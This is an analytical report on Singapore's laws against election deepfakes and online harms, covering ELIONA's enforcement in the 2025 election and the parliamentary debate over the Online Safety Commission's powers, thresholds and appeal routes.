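The ban does not apply to election news from an "authorised news agency". The Act defines this as an outlet with a newspaper permit, or with a broadcasting licence granted under section 8 of the Broadcasting Act or treated as granted under section 9. Section 9 covers class licences, which apply to a whole type of service, according to an older text of that Act on CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. An independent news site operating under a class licence could therefore argue that it qualifies, but a volunteer fact-checker with no licence could not. Even a licensed outlet is exempt only for news, so the ordinary test would still apply to its comedy.

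He Ting Ru opposed the exemption for news outlets because she thought it gave them too much freedom. She argued that reporters can describe a fake without reproducing it, and that readers who skim the headline and picture may take it for real. She disliked the "two-tier media landscape" this would create and asked what would hold exempt outlets to account. Teo said she was puzzled, since He Ting Ru had also called for educational videos that would probably have to show such content. Teo added that news agencies have a duty to report fairly and accurately, and that they already republish scam images to warn the public.

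Teo gave a convincing reason for letting journalists show a fake, but not for requiring a licence to do so. Someone without a licence who reposts a deepfake to expose it cannot use the defence of ignorance, because they know it is false. They would have to argue that their post is not election advertising, or that their commentary stops viewers from believing the clip. An exemption for anyone who reproduces a fake in order to report or correct it would serve Teo's purpose without treating people differently based on whether they have a licence.

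### The 2025 election

The ban first applied in the general election of 3 May 2025, after the government issued the writ on 15 April. CNA found 73 AI-generated election videos on TikTok from 15 to 19 April, compared with 64 in the month before, according to The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025). Some were obvious jokes showing politicians in football kit or imperial robes. But 11 of the 73 contained generated or manipulated visuals of prospective candidates and might have broken the law, according to Connected to India's *Surge in AI videos on Singapore GE2025 raises concerns* (2025).

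There appears to be no public record of a direction against these videos or any other deepfake of a candidate. Teo had promised to tell the public about directions, so officials probably issued none. They did issue directions over other content. On 25 April, the Ministry of Home Affairs and the Elections Department announced that IMDA had ordered Meta to block several Facebook posts by foreigners (MHA, 2025). One supported a candidate, and another accused several Malay-Muslim MPs of failing to represent their community. The government said the posts interfered in domestic politics and urged people to vote on racial and religious lines.

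These directions depended on a part of ELIONA separate from its deepfake ban. The explanatory statement in Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) shows that foreigners were already forbidden to publish election advertising, but the Returning Officer could not issue directions against it until ELIONA extended the power. Officials therefore blocked people's real political opinions using a law that Teo had promoted as a response to deepfakes. IMDA, an agency of Teo's own ministry, also had a direct part in policing the election because it issued the orders as Assistant Returning Officer.

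The most prominent deepfake of the period, a video that appeared to show former president Halimah Yacob criticising the government, fell outside the ban. Halimah reported the video, but section 61MA did not protect her because she was not a candidate, although International IDEA describes the video as a violation of the 2024 rules. Zhulkarnain and Nair had identified a similar gap.

Teo judged that Singapore had largely avoided a spike in malicious deepfakes and that most AI content was light-hearted, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Laws alone not enough to combat deepfakes and misinformation, says minister* (2025). She partly credited users who flagged suspicious posts. The law may have deterred malicious fakes, or few people may have planned any. The rise in AI videos after the writ suggests that the ban did not deter most people from making political jokes, although nobody can count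 the realistic parodies that people decided not to post.

### The missing code of practice

Teo's main answer to MPs who wanted longer protection was a new code of practice under POFMA, which she intended to issue in 2025. It would require major platforms to counter the abuse of manipulated content at all times, for example by labelling it. In March 2026 the POFMA Office's *Codes of Practice* still listed only three codes, on credible sources, political advertisements and the abuse of online accounts. The government does not seem to have issued the promised code since. The new codes it issued in August 2026 were under OCHA, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Issuance Of Codes Of Practice Under The Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026). Chee (2026) reported in *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code* that the social media code requires Facebook,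 Instagram and TikTok to verify advertisers and block suspected scam advertisements.

Without the POFMA code, officials must deal with political deepfakes between elections case by case. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim asked whether the government tests videos of political office-holders on vulnerable groups before deciding that the videos are too obviously fake to need a POFMA direction. MDDI (2026) replied that it weighs a range of factors, but did not say that it runs such tests. Two months later, CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) reported that about 500 videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia had drawn more than 3 million views. A labelling code would not stop every such video, but it would restrict speech much less than removal does and give makers of honest parody a recognised way to identify their work.

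## Does the online safety law give officials too much power over speech?

Unlike ELIONA, which protects election candidates for a few weeks at a time, OSRA protects ordinary residents year-round. It lets one official, the Commissioner of Online Safety, order a post removed on suspicion that it harmed someone. Few in Parliament disputed that victims need faster help, but the Workers' Party objected that people whose posts the Commissioner wrongly restricts would have too little protection.

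### The problem the law answers

Content creator Renae Cheng spent two years dealing with AI-generated TikTok videos that showed a stranger kissing and groping her, according to AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026). The harasser, who lives overseas, also sent her rape and death threats.

Remedies for victims like Cheng were slow. When Teo introduced the bill on 5 November 2025, she cited an IMDA study (Teo, 2025, *Second Reading Opening Speech By Minister Josephine Teo*). The study found that platforms took about five days or more to act on valid reports of harm, and never acted on many of them. Victims also found court cases complex and expensive, and often could not identify who had harmed them.

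Teo also cited a study by SG Her Empowerment (SHE), a group that supports victims of online harm, in which three in four victims chose not to voice opinions online for fear of becoming targets. A law that gets abuse removed quickly may therefore allow some people to speak more freely while restricting others.

### The 13 harms

The law applied to only five of the 13 harms when the Online Safety Commission opened, according to the Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission Launch Annex*. The government is phasing in the other eight.

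| Harm | What it covers | In force from 29 June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Online harassment | Threatening, abusive, insulting, sexual or indecent material likely to distress someone | Yes |
| Doxxing | Publishing someone's identity information, apparently to distress them | Yes |
| Online stalking | Repeated unwanted contact or similar conduct | Yes |
| Intimate image abuse | Sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones | Yes |
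| Image-based child abuse | Sexual, violent or abusive images of a child, real or generated | Yes |
| Online impersonation | Pretending to be another person without consent | No |
| **Inauthentic material abuse (deepfakes)** | Realistic but false depictions of a person's words or actions, likely to distress them | No |
| Online instigation of disproportionate harm | Urging others to pile on to someone | No |
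| Incitement of violence | Material likely to incite violence against a group | No |
| Incitement of enmity | Material likely to incite hatred of a group | No |
| Publication of false material | False statements about a person that are likely to cause harm | No |
| Publication of a statement harmful to reputation | Statements likely to damage someone's reputation and cause further harm | No |
| Non-consensual disclosure of private information | Publishing information that was not widely available, if likely to distress the person | No |

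Fake nudes already count as intimate image abuse, which limits the effect of the delay to the deepfake category. The category will add fakes that are not intimate, such as a video of a teacher making a racist remark. The category applies only if a reasonable person would believe the fake, a stricter test than ELIONA's.

The law provides a milder remedy for false material and damage to reputation, two of the categories that a politician might be most tempted to use. Rahayu Mahzam (2025), a junior minister at MDDI, explained in *Second Reading Opening Speech By MOS Rahayu Mahzam* that victims of these harms can generally get only a right of reply, which puts their side next to the original post.

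### From a report to a court

A case can go through up to seven steps, which the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026) and the ministers' speeches describe:

1. A victim of harassment or stalking first reports the post to the platform and waits 24 hours. Victims of doxxing, intimate image abuse or child abuse images can skip this step.
2. The victim reports to the Commission, free of charge. The Commission does not search for harmful posts itself.
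3. The Commissioner considers whether there is reason to suspect that a listed harm took place.
4. If so, the Commissioner may issue a direction to the author, a group administrator or the platform.
5. Anyone eligible who disagrees has 14 days to ask the Commissioner to reconsider.
6. They then have another 14 days to appeal to an Appeal Committee, for a fee of S$200.
7. After that they can apply for judicial review of whether the decision was lawful.

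An individual who ignores a direction faces a fine of up to S$20,000, 12 months in jail, or both. The maximum fine for a company is S$500,000, and the Commissioner can order internet providers to block its service. MDDI (2026) said in July that each direction will include a compliance deadline, but gave no standard length.

The direction normally stays in effect during reconsideration or an appeal, under sections 58 and 63 of the Act, as reproduced on the website LawPlayer. This protects victims whose intimate images would otherwise stay online during the appeal, but it disadvantages people whose posts are time-sensitive.

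Victims can also sue. A platform that receives a formal notice of harm must take reasonable steps, and 12 large services have fixed deadlines of six to 48 hours. The law minister, Edwin Tong, said in September that the government would work with platforms to speed up their responses, according to Chee (2026), in *Govt will work with designated platforms to respond faster to online harms*. Elysa Chen, an MP, had warned that the risk of liability might lead platforms to remove too much. Tong (2025), in *Closing Speech by Minister for Law and Second Minister for Home Affairs*, replied that it was "not a bad thing" if platforms and users paused to consider whether a post crossed the line. Pausing is sensible for someone about to post an insult, but a platform with a six-hour deadline may find it easier to delete a doubtful post than to consider it.

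### Is suspicion enough?

He Ting Ru moved the Workers' Party's amendments, and Andre Low argued for those concerning officials' powers. In *Speech by Andre Low On Evidence, fairness, and judicial oversight*, Low (2025) said that "reason to suspect" was too low a threshold for ordering removal, and proposed "reasonable grounds to believe" instead. He cited Britain's Online Safety Act, under which suspicion is enough to open an investigation but enforcement requires belief.

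Rahayu replied that the government had considered and rejected the higher threshold because the Commissioner needs to act quickly. Police already use the lower one when they take protective action, and it also appears in OCHA. In a second speech, *Second reading Closing Speech by MOS Rahayu Mahzam* (2025), she added that the test is objective, so a complainant cannot meet it just by feeling offended, and that giving the Commission false information is an offence.

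The Act makes the threshold lower than the phrase alone suggests. According to LawPlayer's *Section 26 — Part 5 direction*, the Commissioner may form a suspicion "solely on the basis of an examination of the report", without investigating. This seems reasonable for an intimate image, because the image is most of the evidence. It is riskier for harassment, because an angry message can look different once the official has read the messages before it. Rahayu acknowledged that harassment reports need closer study, but the Act applies the same threshold to both kinds of report.

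### Fair comment and the public interest

Low's next objection was that the definitions could cover legitimate speech. Harsh but fair criticism of a public official might count as harassment if a reasonable person would find it insulting and likely to cause distress. The Workers' Party proposed three exceptions:

- Fair comment on a matter of public interest would not be harassment.
- Publishing private information would be allowed if the public interest in disclosure outweighed the public interest in privacy.
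- A post relating to a matter of public interest would not count as instigating disproportionate harm.

Rahayu objected that exceptions would automatically prevent the Commissioner from acting on some posts. The bill instead lets the Commissioner weigh fair comment and public interest alongside other factors, such as how severe the harm is. In *Second reading Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo (2025) agreed that public interest was important but said an overriding exemption could "provide a shield to bad online actors".

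Their argument is strongest against the third exception. Almost any online mob can point to some matter of public interest, so the exception might have protected the pile-ons the category is meant to stop. The argument is much weaker against the second exception, which was not automatic because it already required someone to weigh disclosure against privacy. The government also accepted exceptions elsewhere in the same law. Obvious parody does not count as impersonation, and a call to vote for a candidate does not count as instigation of disproportionate harm.

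The factors protect authors less than a defence would, because the Commissioner "may" consider whether the conduct was reasonable but does not have to, as LawPlayer's *Section 27 — Part 5 direction* shows. The Act also refers to whether a direction would be contrary to "public policy", although Rahayu had said "public interest" in Parliament. Public policy could well include the public's interest in learning about wrongdoing, but the term is less direct. It helps that Tong, answering another of Low's questions, confirmed that the Commission and the courts can use ministers' statements in Parliament to interpret the Act.

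### A journalist who publishes leaked documents

Low gave the example of a journalist who publishes leaked documents exposing corruption in a government-linked entity. The documents might show, for instance, that a manager took payments from a contractor, and the manager might then ask the Commissioner to have the article removed.

Low referred to clause 11 of the bill, now section 11 of the Act. According to LawPlayer's *Section 11 — Non‑consensual disclosure of private information*, private information is anything about a person that was not widely available before publication. The payments were secret, the manager did not consent, and a reasonable person would expect the article to cause distress or humiliation. The article therefore fits the definition, even if every word is true.

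The Commissioner could still decline to act. Rahayu said the Commission will take it into account if someone "exposes serious wrongdoing", so a direction against this article would contradict the government's assurance. But the Commissioner would not have to respect any right of the journalist to publish. If the Commissioner did issue a direction, the journalist would have to make the article inaccessible in Singapore and then seek reconsideration. On appeal, the committee would consider whether the harm took place and whether the response was proportionate. The journalist would probably lose on the first point and have to rely on the second.

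None of this can happen yet, because section 11 is among the eight categories that did not come into force in June. For now the manager could try to report the article as doxxing, but would need to show that the journalist appeared to have named them in order to cause distress, which is difficult if the name is part of the story. The government still has time to deal with Low's example. The minister can make regulations on which information counts as private, and could exclude evidence of crime or corruption. Singh (2025), then Leader of the Opposition, had already complained in *Speech by Pritam Singh On OSRA* that the definition "reads too widely", and asked whether it would cover information behind an expensive paywall. Rahayu gave medical history as an example of private information but did not answer the question about the paywall.

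### Who checks the Commissioner?

The Minister for Digital Development and Information appoints both the Commissioner and the panel that hears appeals against the Commissioner's decisions. Low argued that someone facing a coercive order should be able to go to court, but did not accuse the Commissioner or the panel of bias. The Workers' Party proposed an appeal to the High Court on three grounds: that the decision was wrong in law, that the harm did not happen, or that compliance was technically impossible.

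Rahayu replied that the panel would be independent and that judicial review would remain available. Teo had also said that long appeals could retraumatise victims. The panel's membership partly supports this answer. Its chair, Leslie Chew, is a law dean and former senior district judge, and the other five members include academics, a psychiatrist and a psychologist. The panel is probably better qualified than most judges to assess distress.

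But the ministers did not explain why such a narrow appeal would cause unacceptable delay. POFMA, which critics usually cite as Singapore's harshest law on speech, already allows a High Court appeal on broadly similar grounds, so OSRA gives authors less access to a judge than POFMA does. OSRA could also have let the High Court hear the appeal while the direction stayed in force, which would have kept the victim protected.

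The bill lets the minister give the Commissioner general or special directions, and Singh asked what these might be. Teo said there was "no intent" to use them to interfere in specific cases, and gave resource prioritisation as an example. This assurance is useful but does not bind a later minister. Singh also asked why the Commissioner need not give reasons after reconsidering a case, but Rahayu's reply did not explain this. The Appeal Committee must record its reasons in writing, but under *Section 64 — Determination of appeal against Commissioner’s reconsidered decision* (LawPlayer) it has to tell the appellant only its decision. An author may therefore have to prepare an appeal, or an application for judicial review, without knowing why they lost.

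### The exemption for public agencies

The Commissioner cannot issue directions to public agencies, and victims cannot sue them under the new provisions. Low asked why, and what someone could do if a rogue public employee harassed them from an official account.

Tong answered that legislation does not generally bind the government unless it says so, and that the government cannot use OSRA on its own behalf either. But Parliament can choose to bind the government, and Tong's answer does not explain why it should follow the convention here. Agencies also have more access to OSRA than he suggested. They cannot claim to be victims, but Rahayu confirmed that they can file a report for a victim who authorises it, such as a member of their staff. The ministers did not answer Low's question about the rogue employee, though that person's victim might be able to use other laws.

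### Reducing a post's reach

An engagement reduction direction requires a platform to limit the spread of a class of material without removing it. The Commissioner does not have to hear from affected users first, and Low pointed out that both the author and the victim might be unaware of it. Low called this "a shadow ban" and asked why the Commissioner would need it when stronger orders were available.

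Rahayu gave the example of a victim whom many people are insulting. A platform could temporarily limit posts that mention the victim's name, which would slow the spread of similar abuse. That is a plausible use, but it would also limit a post defending the victim or a news report about the case. Rahayu did not say whether anyone would tell the people whose posts were limited.

Low had also asked whether authors could appeal when the Commissioner sends a direction to a platform instead of to them. The government has since answered much of this in the launch annex, which says that authors can seek reconsideration if a platform must disable access to their material, and so can the owners of restricted accounts. Its summary does not mention authors whose posts lose reach. The annex is also inconsistent about whether the Commissioner can order engagement reduction yet. It leaves this out of its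 table of directions effective from 29 June, but includes it among the orders that Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X, TikTok and the local forum HardwareZone can receive.

This is the government's least satisfactory answer. An author who does not know about an order cannot challenge it, even if they have the right to. Requiring platforms to notify affected authors, at least after the immediate danger has passed, would not stop the Commissioner from acting quickly.

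### What happened to the amendments

Teo asked the Workers' Party to withdraw its amendments, saying the bill already covered some of them and others could limit help for victims. Singh had said the party would support the bill even without them. Parliament passed it after more than eight hours of debate in which 23 MPs spoke, according to Viet Nam News' *Singapore Parliament passes online harms bill after more than eight hours*. The Act keeps "reason to suspect", and LawPlayer's *Section 63 — Appeal against Commissioner’s reconsidered decision* shows that it also keeps the bar on further appeals.

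Some of the amendments would have broadened the law. He Ting Ru (2025), in *Speech by He Ting Ru On Speech on Online Safety*, wanted to add sexual grooming and the promotion of suicide or self-harm to the list of harms. Rahayu replied that other laws already cover both, and that grooming often takes place over many messages that each look harmless. The minister can add new harms to the list later without another Act, a power Rahayu promised to use "judiciously".

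### Civil society and the record of POFMA

Groups that work with victims have mostly pressed for more help. SHE's research shaped the bill and it is now one of the Commission's partners, so it is not a neutral judge of the law. AWARE, a women's rights group, had recommended counselling orders for perpetrators, and He Ting Ru raised this in the debate. Rahayu pointed to a planned scheme of volunteer programmes that prosecutors could take into account when someone has disobeyed a direction.

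CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil-society groups, is more worried about speech. It objects that OSRA's categories are vague, and cites the government's record under POFMA. Singapore used that law to block MalaysiaNow, a Malaysian news site, in November 2025, and had earlier blocked East Asia Forum, an academic site based in Australia. The government justifies such blocks by saying that the site failed to comply with a direction. An editor who stands by an article must either publish the correction notice anyway or risk losing readers in Singapore.

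These cases are a reason for caution about OSRA, but they do not show how the Commissioner will behave. Under POFMA a minister starts the process, often over criticism of the government, whereas under OSRA it usually starts with a report by a victim or on a victim's behalf. But ministers are individuals too, and the definition of harassment does not exclude them as victims. Teo said that the Commission must not appear to take sides, "whether or not political personalities are involved", and a politician's complaint about a critic would test that promise.

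### The Commission's first months

The Commission received around 200 cases in its first month (AsiaOne, *Singapore's new Online Safety Commission has seen around 200 cases*, 2026) and more than 500 reports in its first two months. Most of these reports concerned doxxing and harassment (Zachariah, *500+ reports in 2 months*, 2026). More than 90% of the reports referred to platforms had been resolved (Sardar, *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months*, 2026).

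The number of reports suggests that victims needed the service, but it is little help in judging overreach, because a resolved report could involve an obvious threat or a post that the platform should have left up. There appear to be no public figures on how many directions the Commissioner has issued, how many people have asked for reconsideration or appealed, or how often they succeeded. The Workers' Party had proposed an annual report to Parliament covering the number of directions and the kinds of people who received them. Rahayu preferred to let the Commission decide what to publish, but told MPs they could ask for missing figures through parliamentary questions.
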